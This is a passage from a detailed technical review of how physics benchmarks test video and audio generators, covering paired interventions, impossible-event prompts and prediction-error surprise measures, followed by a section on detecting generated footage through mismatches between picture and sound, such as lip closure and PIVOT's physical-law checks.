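Neither AV-Phys Bench nor AcoustiTrace includes the generators that came out later in 2026, such as Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0. In September, *ORAV* (2026) compared these three with Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni on 380 tasks. Seedance 2.5 came first, ahead of Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3. But the AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, mainly rated how well each clip carried out its task, so a clip with the wrong echo could still win.

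The only hint about timing comes from *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), the October report on the generator of that name. People preferred MiniMax H3 to Kandinsky on most criteria, but most comparisons of synchronization in clips made from text ended in a tie. The ties may mean that competent models no longer differ much in timing, or that some clips contained little to synchronize.

Open models still sometimes pair a picture of one thing with the sound of another. *Beyond Co-Generation* (November 2026) tested LTX-2.3 and JavisDiT++ on prompts that several animals or instruments could satisfy. One clip showed cattle with the sound of clucking chickens, and another showed a zither with the sound of a flute. The picture and the sound each fit the prompt, so the error could be found only by comparing them.

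## What happens when one physical factor is changed

Most of the tests described so far judge each clip by itself, so a model that only imitates can pass them if it has learned from similar recordings. An intervention test compares two clips. The tester changes one physical factor between them, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the output changes as physics requires.

Blowing across the top of a bottle is a simple case. The air inside vibrates at a frequency of

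f = (343 / 2π) × √(A / (V L)),

where A is the area of the neck's opening, L is the neck's effective length and V is the volume of air in the bottle. A 0.75-litre bottle with an opening of 3 square centimetres and an effective neck length of 7 centimetres sounds at about 130 hertz. If someone fills it three-quarters full of water, only a quarter of the air is left and the frequency doubles to 261 hertz, an octave higher.

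A generator that has learned only the typical hoot of a bottle would produce much the same note in both clips, despite the different water levels. Either note would sound fine alone, because few listeners know what note a given bottle should make. Making the hoots more realistic would not help the generator pass, because as long as its notes don't depend on the water level, any difference between them is random and is in the right direction only half the time.

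Paired tests have weaknesses too. A generator's output varies between runs, so a tester needs repeated runs or many pairs to distinguish a response to the changed factor from random variation. An imitator can pass if its training included plenty of both empty and full bottles. A generator that has learned the shortcut "fuller bottles sound higher" will pass a test that checks only the direction of the change, though it will probably get the size wrong.

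### Paired prompts for sound

*PhyAVBench* (Xie, Lei and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, applied this idea to generated sound. Its 337 groups of paired prompts cover 41 kinds of effect. The two prompts in a pair differ in one factor, such as whether a wrench falls on concrete or carpet, or whether someone taps a thin or a thick steel plate. Unlike the prompts in AV-Phys Bench, these never mention the expected sound. The researchers had 184 people act out the scenes, which produced 11,605 new videos, about 17 for each prompt. Because the recordings were new, the generators could not have trained on them.

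To score a generator, a program called CLAP turns each soundtrack into a long list of numbers, with similar sounds getting similar lists. Subtracting the average list for the real concrete recordings from the average for the real carpet recordings gives an arrow that represents the real change. The two generated soundtracks give a second arrow. The score compares the arrows:

c = (1 + cos θ) / 2

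f = exp(−5 (p − 1)²)

score = (c + f) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the arrows, and p is how far the generated sound moves along the real arrow, as a fraction of the real change. The first term measures how close the change is to the right direction, and the second how close it is to the right size. If a generated sound changes in exactly the right direction but half as much as it should, c is 1, f is 0.29 and the score is 0.64.

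Sora 2 scored highest, at 0.4512, but this is less than 45 percent of the way from no response to a perfect one, because a generator that ignores the changed factor still scores about 0.25. Such a generator gets about 0.5 for c, since a random arrow is on average at right angles to the real one, and almost nothing for f. Random variation can raise its score, since a random change is sometimes about the right size. The third column below estimates the score each model would get if its changes varied just as widely but were unrelated to the prompt, assuming a bell-shaped spread around zero.

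| Model | Score | Estimated score for random changes | Average change in the right direction (real change = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Kling 2.6 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ovi | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| LTX-2 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| JavisDiT | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
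| JavisDiT++ | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The five commercial models respond to the changed factor, though much more weakly than real sound does, and the four open models barely respond. Even a perfect generator would score below 1, because real recordings of one scene differ in room and microphone, so the change within a single pair rarely matches the average change.

The order within the commercial group is less certain. Xie and colleagues ran the commercial models on only 100 randomly chosen pairs, and Sora 2's lead of 0.04 over Wan 2.6 could be due to chance. When they replaced CLAP with another program, CAV-MAE-Sync, Wan 2.6 came first, Sora 2 third and Veo 3.1 seventh.

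Pairs about reverberation, such as a bathroom and a gymnasium, were among the easiest, with an average of 0.41 across all models. Echo had the lowest scores in AcoustiTrace, where it had to fit the room in the picture. The prompts here name the kind of place, so a generator can associate the word "gymnasium" with a long echo without estimating the size of any room.

The researchers also tested models that add sound to a finished video. The best of them, MMAudio, scored 0.40 when given the real recordings with the sound removed. This was no better than Sora 2's score, even though Sora 2 worked from the text alone.

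### Soundtracks for silent video

Li, Gururani and colleagues studied video-to-audio models in more detail in *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation* (May 2026). Their benchmark, FlatSounds, uses 185 clips that they filmed indoors with phones. Because the video is real, any physical error must come from the generated soundtrack.

FlatSounds has 268 tests. In 178 of them, the model adds sound to two videos that differ in one factor, such as the material of a spoon, how full a jar is, or whether someone claps in a furnished room or a stairwell. Software stretches or compresses the second video so that its impacts happen at the same times as those in the first. The other 90 tests use a single video. For instance, if someone plays ascending notes on a piano, the pitch should rise.

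The software measures nine properties of the sound, including pitch, attack time and reverberation time. In the paired tests, it usually checks only whether a property changes in the right direction. Each model makes ten soundtracks per video, and its score, which the researchers call confidence, depends on the share that pass. MMAudio-Phys, a version of MMAudio that the team had trained further on physically detailed captions, had the best score, 0.306.

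Chance would give a score of about 0.40 here, compared with the 0.306 observed. This is lower than the 0.50 of a coin toss because changes that are too small count as failures. To count, a change must exceed 2 percent of the average value or a quarter of a standard deviation, whichever is larger. Suppose a model ignores the changed factor, so that its differences scatter around zero in a bell curve. It then has a 40 percent chance of a large enough change in the right direction, a 40 percent chance of one in the wrong direction and a 20 percent chance of a change too small to count.

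The benchmark also weights each soundtrack by averaging the share of impacts it places on time and a score for how well the kind of sound fits the scene. For MMAudio-Phys these average 0.83 and 0.63, so a typical weight is 0.73. If the benchmark adds up the weights of the correct soundtracks and divides by the number of all soundtracks, the score expected by chance falls to 0.73 × 0.40, or 0.29. It falls further because some soundtracks fail automatically when the software cannot find the impacts in them. This estimate does not cover tests in which the sound should stay the same, but in the rest, even the best model does not clearly beat chance.

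The researchers ran every model with and without a written caption of the scene.

| Model | Confidence with caption | Confidence without | Impacts on time with caption | Impacts on time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAudio-Phys | 0.306 | 0.289 | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| HunyuanVideo-Foley | 0.305 | 0.296 | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| ThinkSound | 0.228 | 0.219 | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| MMAudio | 0.226 | 0.221 | 75.0% | 75.8% |
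| FoleyCrafter | 0.205 | 0.217 | 66.5% | 83.4% |

Captions raised the confidence of four of the five models and worsened the timing of all five. Li and colleagues conclude that the models get physical information from the text and use the video mainly for timing, and that the part of the model that processes video has not learned to recognize physical properties. The table supports this only weakly, though it may be right. The largest gain from a caption is 0.017, and all the scores are so close to chance that the models may have gotten very little physical information from either source. Timing also worsened only slightly, by at most 1.3 percentage points, in every model except FoleyCrafter.

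Training on better captions made more difference than supplying a caption when generating a soundtrack. MMAudio-Phys beat the original MMAudio by 0.08 with captions and by 0.07 without them. Part of that gain probably comes from better timing, since soundtracks with missing impacts count as failures.

### Gravity, friction and speed

In *PhysResponse* (November 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested interventions on motion, without sound. They built 20 kinds of everyday scene in physics simulators, such as a book sliding into a can or a row of falling dominoes, and varied the gravity, the friction or the starting speed. They gave ten generators a starting image and a prompt that stated the physical values as numbers, such as a can's starting speed of 1.61 metres per second. Each generator ran 100 cases with four styles of prompt, for a total of 4,000 clips.

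The software measures a generator's response by replaying the scene in the simulator with many different values. The gravity whose motion best matches the clip is the clip's effective gravity. The software has to hold the other conditions fixed, because motion often reveals only a combination of them. A block sliding on a level surface slows down at a rate of

a = μ g,

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. A block that slows by 2.94 metres per second every second could have a friction coefficient of 0.3 on Earth or 0.6 where gravity is half as strong.

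On the simulator's own videos, this method was wrong by 3.6 percent for gravity, 1.4 percent for friction and 1.1 percent for speed. The lowest errors for any generator were 73.5, 68.7 and 53.5 percent, respectively. MiniMax H3 had the lowest gravity error. Yet when the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, its clip matched a gravity of 11.8, somewhat stronger than Earth's.

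Changing the gravity value in the prompt had almost no systematic effect on how things fell in the generators' videos. Within a scene, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten generators, compared with 0.77 for the simulator. This could be a failure to interpret numbers as well as a failure of physics, because captions of ordinary video rarely state gravity in metres per second squared. Veo 3, which received its request in words, was right only half the time for the Moon and half the time for Earth.

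A second test looks only at the outcome, without measuring gravity or speed. Near a tipping point, a small change in conditions reverses the outcome. In one scene, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf, while a slower book leaves the can on the table. The researchers picked 51 pairs of conditions, with the two conditions in each pair on opposite sides of a tipping point. A generator succeeds on a pair only if it gets both outcomes right. The figures below are for prompts with detailed descriptions.

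| Generator | Right outcome near a tipping point | Right outcome on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 59.3% | 42.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 60.0% | 20.9% |
| MiniMax H3 | 69.6% | 18.7% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 60.8% | 12.5% |
| PhysRVG | 50.0% | 0.0% |

PhysRVG, a version of Wan 2.2 trained for better physics, shows why it matters to judge clips in pairs. Its objects barely move, so its clips show the same outcome on both sides of every tipping point. It therefore scores 50 percent when the software judges clips singly and 0 percent when it judges them in pairs. A generator that chose outcomes at random would get at most 25 percent of pairs right. The standard measures of visual similarity don't detect this problem. On three of them, a frozen copy of the starting image scored better than all ten generators.

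The detailed prompts describe the outcome, so these figures partly reflect how well a generator follows the text. When the prompts gave the physical values but not the outcomes being tested, no generator got more than 12 percent of pairs right.

Errors in the software may also hide some successes. The software agreed with human raters on 79 percent of the events it judged. If its mistakes are independent, it would recognize a perfect pair only about 62 percent of the time, so Wan 2.2's true success rate may be higher than the measured 42 percent. However, a correct outcome is weak evidence that the motion was accurate. Of 2,385 gravity measurements, 929 had a large error even though the outcome was correct.

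The researchers then trained a smaller version of Wan 2.2 on simulated videos of 16 of the 20 kinds of scene. On the four unseen kinds, its gravity error fell from 140 percent to between 40 and 69 percent, and its speed error fell from 93 percent to between 13 and 16 percent. Generators can therefore learn to respond to a physical factor when training varies it systematically, which ordinary footage seldom does. But the unseen scenes contained familiar objects and ranges of gravity and speed, so the result does not show that the model can go beyond its training range, where the models in the Kang study failed. The trained model also got at most 15 percent of the tipping-point pairs right.

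### Prompts that ask for the impossible

An anti-physics prompt changes the physical law instead of the conditions. In *PhyWorldBench*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) included such prompts among the 1,050 they gave to 12 generators from 2024 and early 2025. They reasoned that a generator that merely reproduces patterns from real footage should do much worse when the prompt contradicts that footage.

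All 12 generators did much worse on impossible events. Pika 2.0 had the best overall result, with 26.2 percent of its clips matching both the prompt and the expected physics, but only 1.1 percent of its clips of impossible events succeeded. Kling 1.6 had the highest success rate for impossible events, at 4.2 percent. When a prompt asked for wine with reversed gravity, the result was a still image of an ordinary glass of wine. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that generators mimic their training data and do not understand physics.

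Cui and colleagues extended the idea to sound with 53 prompts in AV-Phys Bench that describe impossible events. In one, a cat opens its mouth and barks like a dog, perfectly in sync with its lips. In another, thunder comes before the lightning. A clip passes on physics only if the impossible event happens as described. Seedance 2.0 passed 66.0% of the ordinary prompts and 20.8% of the impossible ones. Kling 3.0 Omni fell from 34.3% to 18.9%, and the fast version of Veo 3.1 from 21.6% to 11.3%.

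These failures may occur because the generators have learned so strongly how events normally go that they produce the normal version whatever the prompt says, or because they are bad at following unusual instructions. Cui and colleagues favor the first explanation for Seedance and a mixture of the two for Kling and Veo.

The researchers' best evidence is three failed Seedance clips. One prompt asked for bounces on a dry gym floor that sound like splashes. Seedance produced the splashes but also covered the floor with a thin layer of water, which made the sound plausible. Another prompt asked for a voice to become clearer when a helmet's visor closed, but it became muffled. The third asked for a voice to become quieter and duller close to a microphone, but it picked up the breath noises of a real close microphone. All three clips contained the requested objects and sounds but not the impossible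 relation between them. If Seedance had overlooked the word "splash", it would have produced an ordinary thud on a dry floor. Still, these are only three clips, which the researchers chose as illustrations.

The size of Seedance's drop is weaker evidence. Its rate of 0.208 on 53 prompts means 11 successes, compared with 10 for Kling and 6 for Veo. Seedance and Kling were therefore almost equally able to show impossible events, and Seedance dropped further because it had done much better on the ordinary prompts.

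The older generators also seem to have had trouble following instructions. Only 6 to 23 percent of their anti-physics clips showed the right objects and the right event, compared with 18 to 59 percent for prompts about basic physics. This does not fully separate the two explanations either, because the event in an anti-physics prompt is often the violation itself. A useful control would be a prompt that is just as strange but physically possible, such as bounces on a dry floor while a fountain splashes out of view. If generators failed equally often on those prompts, the laws of physics would explain little of their failure on anti-physics prompts.

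The generators' default behavior does not necessarily obey physics. Gu and colleagues also compared prompts for abrupt events with gentler versions of the same prompts, and found success rates of 22.1 percent for the abrupt events and 42.1 percent for the gentle ones. In one clip, a glass fell off a table and stayed whole. Under physical laws it should have broken, so the generator had drifted toward smooth, undisturbed motion.

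Failure on an anti-physics prompt is also poor evidence that a model simulates physics badly. A perfect simulator with fixed laws would fail every such prompt because it could not, for example, make wine fall upward. The prompts mainly test how well a user can control a generator. A request for the Moon's gravity is a better test of simulation because physics determines the correct result.

### Prediction error as a sign of surprise

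Models such as V-JEPA do not generate clips that researchers can check, so researchers measure how badly the models predict a video. The idea comes from experiments with infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. If a model's prediction error is larger when a ball passes through a wall than when it bounces off, researchers may say that the model is surprised and so has some grasp of solid objects. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, examined whether the error justifies this conclusion.

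In the main experiment, a sphere falls toward either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, it then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling, so the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. The model, V-JEPA 2, is given the first 12 of 48 frames and predicts an abstract description of the rest.

| What the sphere does | Possible? | Average prediction error |
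|---|---|---|
| Stops on the solid platform | Yes | Higher |
| Falls through the solid platform | No | Lower |
| Stops in mid-air over the opening | No | Higher |
| Falls through the opening | Yes | Lower |

The error was larger when the sphere stopped, whether or not the event was possible. A tester who used only the opening would have concluded that the model understands gravity, because the impossible event had the larger error, while one who used only the platform would have concluded the opposite. Stopping may have produced the larger error because a sphere that keeps falling continues the motion of the first frames and is easier to predict.

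The researchers also tried to use the error to detect impossible clips. They chose a threshold using 24 separate scenes and labeled every clip with an error above it impossible. Accuracy, averaged over possible and impossible clips, was 53.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method wrongly labeled about 69 percent of the possible clips impossible, including every clip in which a sphere came to rest on the platform.

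Other changes unrelated to physical laws also affected the error. In clips of real-looking collisions and other interactions, repeating a single frame usually gave a larger error than the original motion, and shifting the colors throughout a clip lowered the error. A second study, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), gives an example in which three models had a larger error for the possible event than for the impossible one, and suggests the reason may be that the possible video contained more motion.

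V-JEPA 2 still holds some information about which events are possible, but its prediction error is a poor way to extract it. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations, and it told possible from impossible events 57.9 percent of the time in scenes it had not seen. The same test on a model trained to fill in missing pixels gave 49.2 percent, no better than guessing. The sphere experiment is limited to one kind of simulated scene, with a narrow range of cameras and lighting.

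Training on interventions may make a model's error more useful for telling impossible movements from changes in appearance. In *Two Actions from One State* (2026), a model learned to compare the results of different actions taken from the same situation. The test then either moved an object instantly to another place, which no action could do, or only changed a color. On one task, the model's error was 7.5 times as large for the jump as for the color change, compared with 1.3 times for a similar model without this training. On two other tasks the advantage was smaller, with ratios of 3.4 against 2.5 and 3.0 against 1.9.

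Some researchers already use prediction errors to choose the most physically plausible of several generated videos. Unless they have tested this measure on pairs like those in the sphere experiment, they may only be choosing the motion that is easiest to predict.

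## Using physical disagreement to tell generated footage from recordings

An intervention test requires running the generator again with one thing changed. A newsroom or court that receives a single clip of unknown origin cannot do this and has to judge from the clip alone whether a camera recorded it. Analysts have used disagreement between picture and sound for this purpose since at least 2020, at first in fake videos of people talking and more recently in clips of bouncing balls and falling coins. Their task is harder than grading a world model in one way, because the check must also pass genuine recordings, which often break simple physical relations too.

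### Lips that do not fit the words

People other than ventriloquists have to close their lips to say M, B or P properly. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues used this in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (2020) to test lip-sync fakes, in which software redraws a real person's mouth to fit new words. Speech-recognition software transcribed each soundtrack, a person corrected the transcript, and another program worked out when each sound occurred. An analyst then checked whether the lips were closed in at least one of the six frames around the start of each M, B and P.

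| Videos | M, B and P sounds checked | Lips closed as they should be | Average mismatches in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1,582 | 99.7% | 0.03 |
| Mouth redrawn to fit a new soundtrack | 2,323 | 76.8% | 4.5 |
| Long passages changed by editing the transcript | 166 | 18.7% | 12.9 |
| Short passages changed by editing the transcript | 57 | 70.2% | 3.3 |
| Fakes found online | 66 | 90.9% | 1.5 |

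The test flagged a video if its share of mismatches exceeded the 0.3 percent found in real recordings, so one mismatch was enough to flag a 30-second clip. At that length, the test caught nearly all the laboratory fakes and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the real recordings. It wrongly flagged about 7 percent when software, rather than a person, judged the mouths.

The test is powerful because real speakers almost always close their lips to say M, B or P, and they make these sounds about 21 times in 30 seconds. But it weakens quickly as fakes improve. A program that closed the lips correctly 99 percent of the time would get all 21 right in about 81 percent of 30-second clips (0.99^21), and the test would miss those clips. Agarwal and colleagues expected makers of fakes to start paying attention to these sounds.

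Later detectors learned from data what mismatched speech looks like. *Joint Audio Visual Deepfake Detection* (2021) describes a network that judges picture and sound together, on the reasoning that lips and syllables briefly lose sync when either is fake. Other researchers trained only on real videos, so that their detectors would not depend on any particular kind of fake. *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (2023) used an existing synchronization model to look for unusual speech videos. On FakeAVCeleb, a widely used collection, the detector in *Unsupervised Multimodal Deepfake Detection Using Intra- and Cross-Modal Inconsistencies* (2023) came within 0.3 percent of the best detector trained on labeled fakes. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Bohacek and Farid compared a transcript of the soundtrack with a lip-reading program's transcript of the picture, and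 found that the two differed much more in fakes than in authentic videos.

### What some detectors had learned instead

High scores on these collections did not always mean that a detector had found a mismatch. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) reported that in ASVspoof 2019, the standard collection for fake speech, genuine recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end than fake ones. A model given only the length of the opening silence did well above chance, and published detectors got worse when the researchers trimmed the silence. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the organizers of the 2021 ASVspoof contest removed the pauses from a hidden part of their test, and the top-ranked systems did worse on it.

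In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found a similar flaw in two of the most widely used audio-video collections, one of them FakeAVCeleb. The fakes began with a very brief silence, which alone separated them from real videos almost perfectly. Earlier detectors had exploited this silence and did worse once the researchers removed it. Since a long opening silence was a sign of a genuine recording in another collection, these results suggest that the detectors had learned how each collection was put together.

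Like silence, file size can be such a clue. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) reports a strong association between a file's size, its duration and whether it is real or fake in the collection for the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge, and a similar pattern in FakeAVCeleb. A detector cannot have learned such quirks from a collection if it never trained on that collection's fakes. This was true of the 2023 detector that came within 0.3 percent of the best, so its result is more credible than most from that period.

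### Synchronization detectors on recent fakes

In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) tested detectors on much newer fakes. They paid 496 people to record themselves at home in five languages and got their consent to manipulate the videos. They then made about 380,000 fakes with 11 video programs, eight of them from 2025 or 2026, and four voice-cloning programs.

Each detector's score is its AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50. SpeechForensics, which checks whether lip movements match speech and needs no fakes for training, had the best overall score, 79.79. Its results depended heavily on the program used to make the fake and on whether the speech was real.

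| Program that made the face or mouth | AUC with synthetic speech | AUC with genuine speech |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaLive | 97.01 | 87.71 |
| AvatarForcing | 85.45 | 75.71 |
| MuseTalk | 84.86 | 69.86 |
| LatentSync | 82.30 | 49.29 |
| KeySync | 67.10 | 43.75 |

Segna and colleagues conclude that these detectors may rely too much on disagreement between sound and picture. When a program redraws a mouth to fit genuine speech well, little disagreement may remain. But detectors that used only the picture also did worse with genuine speech, so part of the drop must have another cause. The researchers suspect that synthetic speech makes the programs produce worse pictures.

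Another detector, AVH-Align, scored only 18.51, which means it usually rated the real clip as more suspicious than the fake. Reversing its verdicts would have given 81.49, better than any detector in the comparison. Segna and colleagues suspect its training data, in which the fakes are only partly altered. That does not explain this score, because the version that got it learned only from real videos how well a face and a voice should match. Lip-sync programs may now match lips to a voice more closely than a home webcam does. If so, close agreement can be a sign of a fake.

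People had similar difficulty. Raters judged 63 percent of 30 KeySync clips with genuine speech to be real or probably real, compared with 38 percent of the KeySync clips with synthetic speech and 88 percent of the real videos.

### From faces to events

Lip-sync fakes alter a recording of a real person, and the alteration can leave traces. A fully generated clip has no original recording, so it lacks these traces. *Detecting AI-Generated Video* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 221 works, concludes that detection for such clips shifts toward checking whether they stay coherent over time, whether the events are plausible and where the file came from.

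Detectors built for faces are of little help with other footage, such as a video of a falling coin. *AVFakeBench* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 general-purpose AI models and two specialist detectors on 3,000 clips of people and other subjects, such as animals, traffic and sport. The general-purpose models were better at telling real from fake, but their performance fell by about 70 percent when they had to name the type of forgery or spot a subtle edit. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because it is harder to guess correctly among several answers than between two.

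PIVOT, which Zheng and colleagues released in September 2026, examines a clip in four steps for physical errors in the event itself. One of its developers, Siwei Lyu, also worked on the 2018 blinking test, which fakes could soon pass.

1. **Captioning.** Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each describe the objects and events without judging whether the clip is real.
2. **Measurement.** Software tracks each object in three dimensions and estimates its position, speed, acceleration and visible area. Other software finds each sound and records when it starts, how loud it is, its pitch and how it dies away.
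3. **Choice of laws.** GPT-5.5 receives the captions and a list of the available kinds of measurement, but not the numbers. It chooses about three laws that apply to the event, and states what would count as a violation and when the test would be unreliable.
4. **Verification.** GPT-5.5 compares the numbers with the chosen laws and marks each law as supported, violated or uncertain in each part of the clip. It then gives a verdict. The system repeats this step three times and takes the majority.

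The model needs to choose the laws before it sees the measurements, because otherwise it could look for a law that the clip happened to violate. PIVOT tested the generated ball against two laws, that a passively bouncing ball loses energy and that the time between its impacts shrinks. The ball's rebounds instead rose from 0.64 to 0.75 metres, and its impacts came further apart. Other laws concern materials and sound sources. A coin should sound brighter on a table than on foam board, and a projectile in flight should not produce an unexplained bang.

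Most of these tests check only order or direction. PIVOT checks whether each rebound is lower than the last, but does not calculate gravity and compare it with 9.81 m/s². Zheng and colleagues say that measurements from a single camera are not yet accurate enough for that. To improve them, they trained corrections on 208 simulated ball drops, each seen by four virtual cameras. On simulated drops held back from training, the corrections reduced the average error in an object's distance from 45 to 19 percent. The 0.11-metre rise in the example is 17 percent of the lower height, so a 19 percent error could hide or create such a rise if it varied between bounces, though a constant error would not affect the comparison.

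### How well PIVOT separates real from generated clips

The dataset has 1,464 clips of nine kinds of event. Of these, 513 are real, and the researchers generated the rest by giving a real clip's first frame and a description of the event to Veo 3.1 Fast (456 clips) or Seedance 2.0 (495 clips). Because each generated clip starts from the same frame as a real one, a detector cannot succeed by learning what kinds of scene each source shows. The main comparison uses a test set of 293 clips.

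Zheng and colleagues report two figures for each generator. One is accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on that generator's clips and the real ones combined. The other is

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A),

where C is the number of generated clips caught, M the number missed and A the number of real clips wrongly flagged. Together the two figures determine the counts in the table.

| Method | Accuracy, real and Seedance | Accuracy, real and Veo | Real clips wrongly flagged (of 103) | Seedance clips caught (of 99) | Veo clips caught (of 91) |
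|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIVOT | 70.30% | 72.16% | 15 | 54 | 52 |
| D3 (motion statistics, no sound) | 65.35% | 65.46% | 9 | 38 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 53.96% | 57.22% | 64 | 70 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5, shown frames without sound | 51.49% | 55.67% | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Gemini detected more generated clips than PIVOT but also labeled 62 percent of the real ones fake. GPT-5.5 labeled almost everything real. PIVOT uses the same two models, so its advantage comes from giving them measurements and a specific law to test. PIVOT outperforms D3, a simpler method that needs no training, by only about 5 to 7 percentage points.

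The poor results from direct questioning are consistent with an earlier study, *GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 11 AI models could identify flaws that people had marked in 400 convincing generated clips without sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.70 for inconsistencies between frames, 0.38 for implausible contact between objects, 0.10 for reflections and 0.08 for lighting.

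Sound helps PIVOT. Without its detector for brief, high-frequency sounds, its accuracy fell to 64.85 percent for Seedance and 65.46 percent for Veo. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) describes two clips, one from Veo 3.1 Fast and one from Sora 2, that were judged generated when the sound was included and real when it was removed. Better picture measurements helped PIVOT even more. Without the improved object tracking and the distance corrections, its accuracy fell by nine to ten percentage points.

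The team did not train PIVOT on any of the 1,464 clips, so all of them can serve as a test. The next table gives the counts for the whole collection, again calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Event | Real clips wrongly flagged | Seedance clips caught | Veo clips caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object going down a slope | 0 of 56 | 32 of 56 | 33 of 55 |
| Cart going down a ramp | 0 of 59 | 24 of 59 | 24 of 59 |
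| Slingshot release | 3 of 45 | 10 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Ball collision | 4 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Coin drop | 5 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 13 of 22 |
| Basketball dribbling | 27 of 104 | 51 of 86 | 44 of 52 |
| Catapult launch | 4 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Bouncing ball | 44 of 122 | 88 of 122 | 77 of 122 |
| Balloon deflating | 30 of 51 | 28 of 51 | 25 of 51 |
| All events | 117 of 513 | 262 of 495 | 271 of 456 |

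On the full collection, accuracy is 65.3 percent for Seedance and 68.8 percent for Veo, a few points below the headline figures. The share of real clips that PIVOT wrongly flags rises from 15 to 23 percent.

A flag from PIVOT is stronger evidence for some events than for others. PIVOT flagged none of the 115 real clips of objects or carts going downhill but about half of the generated ones, so a flag on such a clip is strong evidence that it is generated. For bouncing balls, PIVOT flagged 36 percent of the real clips and 68 percent of the generated ones, so a flag only roughly doubles the odds that a clip is generated. Zheng and colleagues attribute the fairly steady results on bouncing balls to the repeated impacts, which allow several checks, but each impact is also another chance for a measurement error to look like a violation of physical law. For balloons, PIVOT flagged real clips slightly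 more often than generated ones.

### What the coin drops imply about better generators

PIVOT flagged 13 of 22 Veo coin drops as generated, but only 3 of 26 from Seedance. It also flagged 5 of the 26 real coin drops, so it flagged Seedance's clips no more often than real ones.

PIVOT's reports show why it caught Veo's coin clips more often than Seedance's. In Veo's clips, a loud sound often came before or after the coin visibly touched the surface, the first impact was silent, or a strong click came when the coin had almost stopped. Seedance usually placed the first sound correctly and made it fade plausibly. PIVOT could attribute later sounds to rolling or friction, and it usually marked weak unmatched ones as uncertain. The gap was similar for slingshots, where PIVOT caught 28 of 45 clips from Veo and 10 of 45 from Seedance.

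One would expect this if the check stops working as generators improve. But the coin test involves only 26 Seedance clips, and PIVOT detected more of Seedance's bouncing-ball clips than Veo's. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of generators.

The two are also competing generators from about the same period, so comparing them does not show how results change over time. Running the same measurements on successive versions of one generator would test this. Zheng and colleagues recommend doing so but have not done it.

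PIVOT detected 53 percent of Seedance clips and 59 percent of Veo clips, although people in AV-Phys Bench passed three times as many Seedance clips on physics as clips from the fast version of Veo 3.1. If PIVOT detected clips mainly by their physical errors, Seedance clips should have been much harder to detect. The tests differ, because the AV-Phys clips were generated from text and covered many kinds of scene. Still, the small gap suggests that people and PIVOT often respond to different errors, or that many of PIVOT's correct detections rest on noisy measurements.

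### False alarms on genuine footage

When most footage is genuine, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 clips that reach a newsroom are generated. At its detection and false-alarm rates for the whole collection, PIVOT would flag five or six of these and about 226 of the 990 genuine clips, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

The real clips in PIVOT's test were also unusually clean. The researchers recorded most of them as short, controlled events, and took only the 14 catapult clips from YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. PIVOT flagged four of these 14. Much ordinary footage has dubbed speech, added music, or sound effects that an editor has moved. Picture and sound really do disagree in such a clip, so a detector is right to report the disagreement, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the clip is generated.

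Agarwal's group ran into this problem with the four fakes they found online. At first, only 45.5 percent of the M, B and P sounds coincided with closed lips. After software shifted the whole soundtrack by up to a second to find the best fit, the figure rose to 90.9 percent, so more than four fifths of the apparent errors had come from audio that was slightly out of sync. Converting or editing a real video can also put its audio out of sync, so without this correction the test could misclassify a genuine recording as fake.

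Compression can also hide errors. The software that judged whether mouths were open or closed was right about 90 percent of the time after heavy recompression. One version was right only 84 percent of the time after the researchers shrank and enlarged the videos. That version tended to mistake open mouths for closed ones, so more fakes would pass. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) notes more generally that compression by online platforms changes the signals detectors rely on. Zheng and colleagues did not test how compression affects PIVOT and do not assume it has no effect.

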